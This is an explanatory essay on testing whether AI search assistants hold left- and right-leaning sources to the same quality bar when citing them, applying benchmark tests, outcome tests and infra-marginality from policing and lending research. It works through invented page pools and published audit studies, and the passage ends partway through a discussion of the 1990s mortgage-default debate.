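# Testing whether an AI assistant holds opposing sources to the same quality bar: outcome tests and infra-marginality

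## What is a source-selection audit, and what would a double standard look like in one?

In a source-selection audit, people outside the company that runs an AI assistant study which web pages the assistant cites in its answers and which it passes over. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the web, write a single answer and attach a handful of links, so they make the choice among sources that readers make for themselves on an ordinary results page. When the possible sources fall into two opposing sides, such as left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, one worry is that the assistant holds one side to a higher standard than the other.

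Economists and statisticians have long asked whether police officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, and whether banks require better credit from minority applicants. Their tests also apply to citations, because in all three cases a decision-maker estimates a probability and acts when it is high enough.

### How an assistant arrives at its citations

The model behind the assistant first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. Small changes in wording can change this decision. In *Sources of Truth*, an audit of answers about mental health, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent 380 requests to gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It searched for 12% of the plain questions and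 88% of those that ended with a request to list sources. An answer written without a search has no candidate pages, so auditors can learn nothing from it about source selection.

If the model does search, it writes its own queries. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about home internet service to another small OpenAI model on 11 days and logged each step. The model turned each question into about four keyword-style queries, which it worded anew each time. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%.

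The search then returns a ranked list of pages. Of the pages retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. The model cited three pages from an average of 26 and relied heavily on their order, citing 44% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. All 22,315 cited addresses came from the search results. These figures describe one small model answering commercial questions, and a larger model asked about politics may search differently.

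A model reads sources after retrieving them and before citing them, but it need not read everything it retrieves. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists separate actions for running a search, opening a page and looking for a phrase inside it. With newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool, Claude can write a short program that discards results before their text reaches the model.

The candidate pool is the set of pages the assistant could have cited for a question, normally those its search returned. The assistant can't select a page that the search never returned, so an imbalance can arise before it compares any pages. Chen and Koudas found evidence of this with brands. The model wrote a brand into its search queries 67% of the time if it had already named that brand for the question without a search tool, and 11% of the time otherwise. They did not look at political outlets, but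 a model that put familiar outlets' names into its queries would skew the pool in the same way. An audit that examines only the choice among pages in the pool will miss this.

### What an outside auditor can see

In the consumer app, the auditor sees the answer and its links. Nguyen and colleagues had seven annotators copy out 15,942 citations by hand from the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used 366,087 citations from conversations on a public site where users compare assistants. Both studies describe in detail what the assistants cited, but neither has a list of the sources they passed over.

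The interfaces that companies sell to developers (APIs) reveal more, but how much varies by company. OpenAI offers an optional field that lists the address of every page the model consulted, cited or not. Anthropic returns the address, title and date of each search result but encrypts the text, so an auditor has to fetch the pages separately, and they may have changed since the search. Google returns the queries and the cited pages but not the uncited results, so an auditor can't see the full pool of candidate sources for Gemini.

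A log can also be incomplete without any sign of it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared pages visited with pages cited in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models the two lists matched almost perfectly, yet 7% of the citations were missing from the search log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the log to roughly the pages the model ended up citing. An auditor who assumed such a log was complete would conclude that the assistant cited nearly everything it found, from either side. OpenAI's logs seem to have become much fuller since, because the 2026 replay showed 26 consulted pages for every three cited.

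An assistant's API and its app can also cite different pools of sources. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their questions through the APIs, gpt-5.4-mini cited 31 websites in the entire exercise, while the ChatGPT app had cited 641 in English alone. The counts were much closer for Perplexity (174 through the API and 221 in the app) and Google (457 and 468). The companies do not disclose which model serves their free apps, so part of the gap for ChatGPT may come from comparing two different models. Either way, the pool of sources observed through OpenAI's API is a doubtful guide to the pool ChatGPT draws on.

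Auditors who cannot get the pool have used substitutes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares the cited pages with the first page of ordinary Google results for the same search. On a scale from 0 to 1, it reports a mean credibility score of 0.73 for the cited pages and 0.61 for the first-page results. That gap measures selection only if the system was choosing from the first page, and it may not have been. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, just 5.6% of the pages that Gemini cited were in Google's top ten for Gemini's own queries, although Gemini and AI Overviews are separate products.

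The other option is to build the assistant oneself. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 their own search tool and archived every message. For a typical question, the model retrieved 12 documents and cited six. The record is complete, but the public doesn't use this system. Source-selection audits study citations, which Selvam and Ghosh stress are visible credit. A page can shape an answer without being linked, and a link doesn't prove that the model relied on the page.

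### The bar and the double standard

To test whether an assistant treats two sides alike, an auditor must label each page by side and quality. Yang, for example, determined an outlet's side from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its links, and its quality from a score that combined several rating lists. Finding a quality measure that both sides could accept is a separate, hard problem. Assume here that it is solved, and let a page's quality *q* be the probability that a checked claim on it is correct. On a page with *q* = 0.90, nine in ten checked claims are correct.

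The formal set-up comes from Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. In their notation, a decision-maker has some information *X* about a case and uses it to estimate *R* = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of a good outcome *Y*. The decision *D* is 1 (yes) if *R* reaches a threshold *t<sub>g</sub>*, which may depend on the group *g* that the case belongs to, and 0 (no) otherwise. For citations this becomes:

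- the assistant cites a page from side *s* if *q* ≥ *t<sub>s</sub>*, and passes it over if *q* < *t<sub>s</sub>*;
- the threshold *t<sub>s</sub>* is the quality bar for that side;
- there is a double standard if *t*<sub>A</sub> ≠ *t*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the bar is 0.70 for side A and 0.80 for side B, and the search returns one page from each side, both of quality 0.75. The assistant cites the page from A but not the equally good page from B. A double standard here means this unequal treatment of equally good pages. The economist Gary Becker defined discrimination this way in 1957. The definition does not depend on how many pages the assistant cites from each side.

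Real assistants don't follow a rule this simple. They also consider whether a page fits the question, and in Chen and Koudas's replay, a page's position in the list mattered a great deal. Gaebler and Goel allow for some of this in a more general version of their result, where the chance of a yes rises smoothly with *R* instead of jumping from zero to one at the bar. The sharp bar is still the easiest to reason about.

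The assistant may also misjudge quality, which is a harder complication. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) distinguish taste-based discrimination, where an officer applies a lower bar to one race, from statistical discrimination, where an officer uses race to estimate the probability of finding something. They test only for the first. An assistant might likewise use an outlet's name to estimate accuracy, and the name might mislead it. Suppose the assistant requires an estimated quality of 0.70 from every page but underrates pages from side B by 0.10. A page from B then needs a true quality of 0.80 to get in. An auditor who measures true quality cannot tell this assistant from one that judges B's pages correctly but holds them to a bar of 0.80. With *q* defined as actual accuracy, both assistants apply a double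 standard, but they would need different repairs.

### Slant and missing voices are different complaints

Many audits instead report that the answers are slanted. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) places each cited website on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and averages the scores over the websites cited in an answer. This average describes the mix of sources that reaches the reader, but not the quality of the pages or which pages the assistant rejected. An assistant that holds both sides to the same bar will give slanted answers if its searches return more good pages from one side. Conversely, an assistant that holds side B to a higher bar may still cite both sides equally often, and so look balanced, if side B's pages are better on the whole.

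Another complaint is that too few viewpoints appear. Nguyen and colleagues found that ten websites received 43.6% of all English-language citations, and Yang reports that citations are concentrated on a few outlets, separately from the finding on their political leaning. An assistant that cites three out of 26 pages will leave out most sources, whatever quality bar it applies.

An Icelandic study, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), has an example of each complaint. The news outlets that the system cited leaned somewhat to the right of the population, and none of 287 answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. The count alone doesn't show whether the search failed to return RÚV's pages or the model saw them and chose others. The model could have applied a quality bar to them only in the second case.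 People who care mainly about balance or variety may reject an equal bar as the goal, and no test of the bar can resolve that disagreement about values.

### The parallel with policing and lending

| | Policing | Lending | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Search a stopped driver | Grant a loan | Cite a page |
| Estimated probability | The driver carries contraband | The applicant will repay | A checked claim on the page is correct |
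| Rule | Search if contraband is likely enough | Lend if repayment is likely enough | Cite if accuracy is likely enough |
| Success | The officer finds contraband | The borrower repays | The claim checks out |
| Which bar does the harm | The lower one | The higher one | The higher one |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the group that is discriminated against depends on whether the decision is a burden or a benefit. A police search is a burden, so a lower threshold hurts the group it applies to. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search drivers of one group once the probability of contraband reaches 30% and drivers of the other only at 35%, which discriminates against the first group. If a bank lends to one group at a 30% chance of repayment and to another at 35%, it discriminates against the second group, because a loan is a benefit. Citations resemble loans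 because publishers want the link, so the side that has to clear the higher bar loses out.

An auditor seldom observes the bar itself, and researchers have relied mainly on two indirect tests.

A **benchmark test** compares how often the decision-maker selects members of each group. The rate might be the share of drivers searched, loan applicants approved, or candidate pages cited. The analyst may first adjust for other differences between the groups, such as income and credit score for loans.

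An **outcome test**, which Becker proposed, compares outcomes among only the chosen cases, such as how often searches find contraband, how often borrowers repay, or how often the claims on cited pages are correct. If side B's cited pages are more accurate than side A's, the test suggests that the assistant held side B to a higher bar.

Both tests can wrongly indicate a double standard when the assistant applies the same bar to both sides. The benchmark test can fail because one side has more good pages. The outcome test can fail because of infra-marginality, which means that averages over all chosen cases can differ between groups even when the bar is the same.

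### A pool of 2,000 invented pages

We try out every test on the same invented pool of pages. An assistant's searches have returned 2,000 candidate pages, 1,000 from each side, and each page has one of three levels of quality.

| Quality *q* | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 pages | 200 pages |
| 0.75 | 200 pages | 300 pages |
| 0.55 | 200 pages | 500 pages |
| Total | 1,000 pages | 1,000 pages |

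Each column shows a side's quality distribution, which is the number of its candidate pages at each quality level. Both sides have excellent and poor pages, but side A's pool is better on average, at 0.83 against 0.69 for side B. The labels A and B are arbitrary and don't stand for actual political camps.

In the base case, the assistant applies the same bar of 0.70 to all 2,000 pages, so there is no double standard, and any test result that indicates one is a false positive.

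## Why do unequal citation shares not show an unequal bar?

In July 2025 Yang published citation counts from 24,069 conversations that people had that spring with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets received 9% of the citations. Yang scored each outlet from −1 (mostly Democrats share its links) to +1 (mostly Republicans do) and classed those below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning. Outlets that scored above 0.5 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 counted as high-quality.

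| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets nearly 50 times for each citation of a right-leaning one, Google's about 33 times and Perplexity's about 20. Most of the other news citations went to outlets in between. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, which is an accurate description of the sources that reach readers. But the imbalance does not show that the models apply a higher quality bar to right-leaning pages.

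### What the counts leave out

To tell from these shares whether the models held both sides to the same quality bar, an auditor would also need to know how many pages from each side the models could have cited and how good those pages were.

If an assistant cites every page that meets a single quality bar, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning citations equals the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages in the pool that meet the bar. OpenAI's figures would fit this rule only if the searches returned almost 50 left-leaning pages that met the bar for each right-leaning one. Nobody counted those pages. A larger citation gap does need a larger difference in supply to explain it, and some readers will find this one hard to believe, but a pool can be lopsided for ordinary reasons. Most questions in Yang's data were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, and an outlet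 that publishes mainly political news would have had few pages on them.

The quality figures can't supply the missing evidence, because they combine all the outlets. Right-leaning outlets received so few of OpenAI's citations that they could all be excellent or all be poor without moving the 96.2% by more than half a percentage point. The figures also leave out the pages that the models passed over.

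Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, the Associated Press received 12.2%, and the top 20 outlets received two thirds. If a model cites the same few outlets repeatedly, thousands of citations may reflect far fewer choices. A strong preference for two news agencies would exclude most other outlets on either side, including those with good pages.

Yang looked for other explanations by running a regression on 9,098 English-language question-and-answer pairs. It adjusted the shares for the company behind the model, the user's country, and the length, topic and purpose of the question, among other things. The baseline was still 18.5% for left-leaning outlets and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. Yang concludes that the pattern stems mainly from the AI systems and not from what people ask them. But a system here includes the search tool and the pages it can find, and the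 regression's variables describe the user, the question and the answer, not the candidate pages. Yang also acknowledges that an outside observer can't pinpoint the cause, since the model's reading of the question, the retrieval and the final selection could all contribute.

### One bar and 1,300 citations

In the invented pool of 2,000 pages, a single bar produces a 30-point gap between the shares of each side's pages that are cited. With a bar of 0.70 for both sides, the assistant cites 600 pages of quality 0.95 and 200 of quality 0.75 from side A. From side B, it cites 200 pages of quality 0.95 and 300 of quality 0.75. It therefore cites 800 of A's 1,000 pages (80%) and 500 of B's 1,000 (50%).

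Side A therefore gets 800 of the 1,300 citations, about 62%, although both sides had the same number of pages available. The whole difference arises because more of A's pages are above the bar, but an audit that reported only the citation share would seem to show favouritism.

Now suppose that side B had better pages: 500 of quality 0.95, 300 of 0.75 and 200 of 0.55. Side A is unchanged. The assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to A and 0.80 to B, so it cites B's 500 best pages and rejects 300 that it would have accepted from A. The counts are again 800 and 500, and the rates 80% and 50%, so neither the shares nor the rates distinguish this assistant from the fair one.

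More balanced shares are no better as evidence of an equal bar. If the assistant raises the bar to 0.80 for side A only, it cites 600 pages from A and 500 from B in the original pool, and A's share falls from 62% to 55%. An auditor looking for balance would record an improvement, even though the assistant now discriminates against A.

Mosleh and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem about social media suspensions in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. One side may lose more accounts because it more often breaks a rule that applies to both.

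### The benchmark test and omitted-variable bias

Comparing the citation rates of 80% and 50% is a benchmark test. It improves on comparing shares of citations because it accounts for how many pages each side had. If B's pool shrank to 100 pages with the same mix of quality, the assistant would cite 50 of them. B's share of all citations would drop to 6%, but its citation rate would still be 50%.

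The test goes wrong when the two sides differ in something that affects the decision and that the auditor has not measured. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. In a linear comparison it has a simple form:

measured gap = β + γ × δ

Here β is the effect of a page's side on its chance of being cited, which the auditor wants to know. The omitted variable raises that chance by γ, and its average differs by δ between the two sides.

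In the base case, the omitted variable is whether a page reaches a quality of 0.70. A page's side has no effect of its own, so β is 0. Reaching 0.70 raises a page's chance of being cited from 0 to 1, so γ is 1. The proportion of pages that reach 0.70 is 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, so δ is 0.30. The formula gives 0 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.30, which is the full gap of 30 percentage points.

The remedy is to compare pages of equal quality.

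| Quality | Cited from A | Cited from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 of 600 | 200 of 200 |
| 0.75 | 200 of 200 | 300 of 300 |
| 0.55 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 500 |

The citation rates for A and B are the same at every quality level, so the apparent favouritism disappears. The comparison also reveals the unequal bar of the assistant that required 0.80 for B. At a quality of 0.75, it cites all of A's 200 pages and none of B's 300.

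So an adjusted benchmark test can work if the auditor measures quality well enough, but a rough measure leaves part of the bias in place. Suppose the auditor's rating identifies the excellent pages but doesn't distinguish 0.75 from 0.55. Among the pages below the top level, the fair assistant cites 200 of A's 400 and 300 of B's 800. The citation rates are therefore 50% and 37.5%, even though these pages have the same rating and faced the same bar. Real ratings are often rough in this way because the organisations that make them usually score whole outlets, not single pages.

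Chen and Koudas found omitted-variable bias in real citations when they tested the advice that consultants give to publishers. One popular tip is to add a block of frequently asked questions to a page. Across all websites, pages with such a block received 18.1% more citations. But among pages of the same website, those with a block received 3.4% fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. The blocks were more common on websites that the engines cited often anyway, appearing on 43% of the pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter.

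Auditors of political sources can't use this solution if they assign sides by outlet, as Yang does. All of an outlet's pages then belong to the same side, so a comparison within one outlet includes no opposing pages. The auditors have to compare different outlets, which also differ in audience, subject matter and style.

Adjusting for more variables can hide discrimination. Suppose raters gave side B's outlets low scores out of political dislike, and the assistant learned the same bias from its training data. An auditor who adjusts for those scores will find that the assistant cites B's pages about as often as their ratings predict, and will miss the bias the audit was meant to detect.

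### Which pool is the right comparison?

Every citation rate needs a denominator, and auditors have used very different ones. The choice can even reverse the direction of the result.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* uses scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sites. On its political scale, the average source fell to the left of zero for all six AI search engines in the study, and for ordinary Google and Bing. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) used the same organisation's ratings to compare Google's AI Overviews with ordinary search results. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. They found that AI search cited fewer left-leaning sources, and more centrist and right-leaning ones, than ordinary search did.

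The two studies cover different products and questions, but both results could hold for a single product. Its citations could be left of the raters' zero and still be to the right of a results page that leans further left. An auditor who wants to call the product biased could therefore pick either direction. Neither comparison accounts for how many good pages each side had.

An older study of a search engine tried to account for what outlets published when comparing them. The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* appeared in June 2019, after Donald Trump had accused Google of suppressing conservative voices. The newspaper's researchers searched Google's news tab for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and gathered 175,000 links.

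They then predicted what share of the links each outlet should receive for each term. The prediction drew on the outlet's popularity on social media, how often it had covered the topic, its accuracy ratings from fact-checking sites, its Pulitzer prizes and a poll about trust in 37 news sources. If Google favoured the left, left-wing sites would receive a larger share than predicted and right-wing sites a smaller one.

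Centre-left sites such as the New York Times received the most links, but only about as many as the model predicted, and Fox News received more than predicted. Counting links alone would have led to a different conclusion. Most far-right outlets received few links because of their poor trust scores, as did Daily Kos, a far-left site.

The results for some individual search terms were less balanced. The New York Times was over-represented in searches for "Trump", and Fox News received far more links than expected in searches for "crime". The Economist suspected that Google was promoting viral stories, which come from different sides on different topics. Gaps in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, so an audit should report results by topic.

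The study is a benchmark test with many adjustments, and it shares their weaknesses. The newspaper conceded that its model will be politically biased if fact-checkers and Pulitzer juries are. Adjusting for popularity is also debatable, because it assumes that outlets with large audiences deserve more links. That assumption was reasonable for testing Google's own account of its ranking, but someone who thinks small outlets should compete on accuracy alone would want a different prediction.

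The credibility gap between the sources in Google's AI Overviews and the ordinary first-page results depends on how many ordinary links are compared. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compares the Overviews' citations with different parts of the results page, using 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026.

| Ordinary results included | Their mean credibility | Mean credibility of AI Overview citations |
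|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Full page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The citation scores vary slightly because each row uses only the searches with a rated source in both lists. The AI Overviews cite slightly less credible sources than those in the top few links. They look much more selective when compared with the full page, partly because half of all first-page links lead to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, while only 14% of the citations do.

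These scores measure credibility, not political side, but political shares would behave the same way. If the top and bottom of a results page differ in political mix, the measured lean depends on how far down the auditor counts.

Of the websites that the AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page, so the system must have found them elsewhere. Their mean credibility was 0.757, compared with 0.724 for the cited websites that were on the first page.

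Aral and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* describes its finer scale as an improvement on their broad categories. The scale probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because cited sources also scored higher in that paper on Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings. The two studies ran different searches at different times, and either difference could have changed both the citations and the search results beside them.

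The Icelandic study *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* compares the audiences of cited outlets with the national population. The researchers tested a public information service before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions using web search. The researchers used a national survey to work out how far each news outlet's audience leaned left or right.

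Of the references, 153 could be matched to nine outlets. Weighted by citations, the outlets' audiences were 0.17 further right than the population, measured as the share of right-wing readers minus the share of left-wing readers. This fairly tests whether the sources resemble the country's readership, but it does not measure how many suitable articles about the European Union each outlet had published. An article's slant may also differ from the politics of its outlet's audience.

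A test of the quality bar must use the candidate pool, because the assistant applies its bar only to those pages. The wider comparisons are still useful, because the product can put one side at a disadvantage even if the assistant treats the returned pages fairly.

### Disparities that arise before selection

Researchers who study the police face a similar problem, because an officer usually stops someone before deciding whether to search them. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) starts from the fact that police records cover only the people whom officers stopped. If officers stop black people on weaker grounds than white people, the records will include many black people who gave officers little cause for concern, and fewer such white people. Treating the two groups alike after the stop may then look fair in the records, but it could hide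 discrimination, because a larger share of the white people had given officers a serious reason to act. The paper analyses the use of force, but the same logic applies to searches.

In a source-selection audit, retrieval takes the place of the stop, except that a biased search tool does harm by leaving pages out.

Suppose the 2,000 invented pages are everything the web contains on a question, and the search tool returns all of A's pages but only B's 200 pages of quality 0.95. The model applies its single bar of 0.70 to what it receives, so it cites 800 of A's 1,000 pages, or 80%, and all 200 of B's. An auditor who looked only at the returned pages might suspect favouritism towards B. But the search tool left out 300 B pages of quality 0.75, while the model cited all of A's pages of that quality. The product as a whole therefore applies a higher bar to B than to A, although the model applies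 the same bar to both.

A search tool can also distort the shares, even if it doesn't select pages by quality. Suppose it misses half of B's pages at every quality level. The model then receives 500 pages from B and cites 250, so B's citation rate among returned pages stays at 50%. But A's share of all citations rises from 62% to 76%, even though the model applies the same bar as before.

Such a difference can first arise when the model decides what to look up. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, followed five models from question to citation during the American midterm campaign. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races, recording more than 15,750 answers in total.

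Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini almost never searched for polls and searched mainly for positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news sites, and it almost never cited government or campaign pages. The news outlet cited most also differed by model: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

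Every model received the same question, so the users' wording can't explain these differences. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one source in ten on the same day. A model that searches for polls will receive pages from outlets that report on polls. If those outlets lean differently from the ones that explain candidates' positions, the model's citations will tend to lean differently too, even before it rejects any pages.

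In the trace by Miyazaki and Thompson, GPT also cited many campaign websites, which an audit of news outlets alone would miss. These sites belong to a political side more plainly than any newspaper does. An auditor would have to decide whether to include them in the pool.

The next difference can arise in retrieval, when the search returns pages. Chen and Koudas estimated how much this step mattered for ChatGPT's answers to commercial questions. They counted each page's citations over 90 days and compared pages of the same website. Then they repeated the searches and recorded how often each page came back and how often it ranked in the top five. These two frequencies explained 32% of the variation in citations (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). Fourteen properties of the pages, including length, age and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

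The 32% may well be an underestimate, because the repeated searches were run after the 90 days and search results change. These searches explained 14% of the variation in citations from the first two weeks but 42% in citations from the last days. None of the 14 page properties measures accuracy, so the comparison can't show that page quality matters little, though it does show how important retrieval is.

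Publishers also influence retrieval. During the study of AI Overviews, a publisher could keep its pages out of the summaries with settings that also restricted its appearance in ordinary search. If outlets on one side used these settings more often, the pool would contain fewer of their pages, and the outlets themselves would have caused part of the gap in citation counts.

Retrieval also affects which pages a model cites through the order in which the pages arrive. Chen and Koudas took 100 questions with eight real sources each and changed only the order of the sources. OpenAI's small model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's small model showed no such effect. If a search tool tends to list side B's pages lower, a model like OpenAI's will cite them less often than equally good pages from side A.

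An auditor can correct for this by comparing pages from A and B at the same position in the list. This tests the model's own choice better, but it also leaves out any disadvantage that the ranking created, so it is the wrong adjustment for judging the whole product. The same problem arises when adjusting for anything else that an earlier step influenced.

Familiarity may matter at several of these steps. Websites that OpenAI's model could name from memory ranked higher in its search results. At the same rank, they also had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. These are correlations, and well-known websites may be better in ways that Chen and Koudas didn't measure. Experiments that change the name on an otherwise identical text can isolate the name's effect on the model's choice, but not on the search.

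The Icelandic researchers saw a lean disappear but could not say which step had produced it. Alongside their main evaluation, they put the same 287 questions to the same Gemini model with the same search plugin and nearly the same instructions. In this second test, the audiences of the cited outlets leaned left of the population by only 0.01, and the public broadcaster RÚV, which the original system had never cited, received 50 citations.

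The researchers knew of two differences. In the new runs, the model had to return its citations as a structured list, whereas earlier the researchers had extracted citations from the references in its written answers. The runs also took place a few days apart. Part of the change may come from how the researchers recorded the citations. They treat the change as a sign that citations depend on the entire configuration and warn against reading it as a like-for-like comparison.

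They also tested the instructions directly by running the questions with and without a list of trusted websites. The list raised those websites' share of citations from 12% to 21%, but the political lean was −0.01 either way.

A fixed double standard inside the model is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original lean, since the same model should have shown it again. The original configuration may still have led the model to judge the outlets differently. RÚV's 50 citations show that the search tool could find the broadcaster's pages on these questions. An auditor would need the original search results to learn whether the tool had found those pages the first time and the model had rejected them.

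## Why can the accuracy of the cited pages mislead as well?

An auditor who can't find out which pages an assistant rejected can still run an outcome test, because the test uses only the accuracy of the pages the assistant cited.

### What a biased decision-maker gives up

Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) treats discrimination as something people pay for. Employers who dislike a group forgo some profit to avoid hiring its members. Economists can rarely observe the lost profit directly, but in mortgage lending the effects of discrimination should be visible. A prejudiced bank accepts white applicants who are only just profitable and refuses black applicants who are equally good. Because it holds black applicants to a higher standard, it should earn more on the loans it does give them. Becker therefore thought that researchers were wrong to compare the refusal rates of similar applicants and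 should have compared the profits on the loans banks made.

An assistant that holds side B to a higher bar rejects good pages in the same way. Suppose it applies a bar of 0.70 to A and 0.80 to B in the invented pool of 2,000 pages. It cites 800 pages from A, and 90% of the claims on them are correct. It cites only the 200 best pages from B, which are 95% accurate, and rejects 300 pages of quality 0.75 that it would have accepted from A. The outcome test correctly indicates that B faced the higher bar.

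The test seemed to avoid the omitted-variable problem because the analyst no longer has to know what the decision-maker knew. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of evasive behaviour, which officers may act on without recording. The missing records can distort a comparison of search rates, but the success rate of the searches reflects everything the officers noticed, recorded or not.

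An assistant might likewise consider a page's date or its author's credentials. For an outcome test, it seems enough to check the claims on the cited pages and compare the two sides. The auditor doesn't need to record such details or know what else the search returned.

### An average over everything above the bar

The trouble is that the auditor measures an average over all the cited pages, while a double standard concerns only the pages near the bar. For side *s*, the measured accuracy is:

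accuracy of cited pages = E[*q* | *q* ≥ *t<sub>s</sub>*]

This is the mean quality of the side's pages that reach the bar. It splits into two parts:

E[*q* | *q* ≥ *t<sub>s</sub>*] = *t<sub>s</sub>* + *m<sub>s</sub>*

Here *m<sub>s</sub>* is the average margin by which the side's cited pages exceed the bar. The gap between the two sides is therefore:

accuracy of B − accuracy of A = (*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>) + (*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>)

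Becker's test attributes the whole gap in accuracy to the difference between the bars. That is correct only if the cited pages on both sides clear their bars by the same average margin, which depends on each side's quality distribution. Economists call the cases well above the bar infra-marginal, hence the term infra-marginality.

In the base case, the assistant applies a bar of 0.70 to both sides. The accuracy of the cited pages is:

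- side A: (600 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.75) / 800 = 0.90
- side B: (200 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.75) / 500 = 0.83

A's cited pages exceed the bar by 0.20 on average and B's by 0.13. These margins account for the entire accuracy gap of seven percentage points, but the assistant would appear to favour B under the outcome test. It seemed to favour A when judged by its citation rates, which were 80% for A and 50% for B. Supporters of either side could therefore mistake a statistic for evidence of bias, even though the assistant holds both sides to the same bar.

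The test can also miss a double standard that exists.

| Bar for A | Bar for B | Accuracy of cited A pages | Accuracy of cited B pages | Outcome test suggests | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 90% | 83% | B favoured | Same bar |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 90% | 95% | A favoured | A favoured |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 83% | 83% | Same bar | A favoured |

With a bar of 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B, the assistant cites all of A's pages, including 200 of quality 0.55, and rejects 500 B pages of the same quality. A's many excellent pages offset its poor ones, so the cited pages from A and B have the same average quality.

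Comparing only the weakest pages cited from each side would always give the right answer. With a single bar of 0.70, the weakest cited pages have quality 0.75 on both sides. With bars of 0.50 and 0.70, they have quality 0.55 on side A and 0.75 on side B. But an auditor can't easily identify these marginal pages, because quality here is a probability, and a page of quality 0.75 may well pass the few checks that anyone has time to make.

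Pierson and colleagues show the same effect with police searches for weapons. Suppose white pedestrians have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying a weapon, and black pedestrians have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell which chance each person has, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find weapons in 75% of their searches of white people and 50% of their searches of black people. The bar is the same for everyone, but the outcome test suggests that officers search black people on weaker evidence. The success rates carry almost no information about the bar, because nobody is close to it. Officers who searched at 5% or at 45% would have had the same results.

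The test may even point to the wrong group. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search drivers from one group if the chance of finding contraband is at least 30%, and drivers from the other if it is at least 25%. They find contraband on 39% of the drivers they search from the first group and 44% from the second, so the test wrongly indicates that the first group faced the lower bar. Risk varies more widely in the second group, so the drivers searched there carry contraband more often. In the same way, a side whose pages are mostly either excellent or plainly bad could seem to have faced a high bar even if the assistant applied a low one.

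### The dispute over mortgage defaults

American economists argued about this problem in the 1990s, after a 1992 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston reported discrimination in mortgage lending. Yinger's *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* summarises the study's finding that lenders were about 60% more likely to refuse black and Hispanic applicants than comparable white applicants. The study was a benchmark test with unusually thorough adjustments, because the researchers first interviewed lenders and then controlled for every credit characteristic that the lenders said they considered.

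Becker objected to the Boston study in a *Business Week* column in April 1993. He argued that if banks discriminated, their black and Hispanic borrowers should default less often than their white ones, but that black borrowers were defaulting more often. Other commentators made the same point and concluded that the study was flawed.

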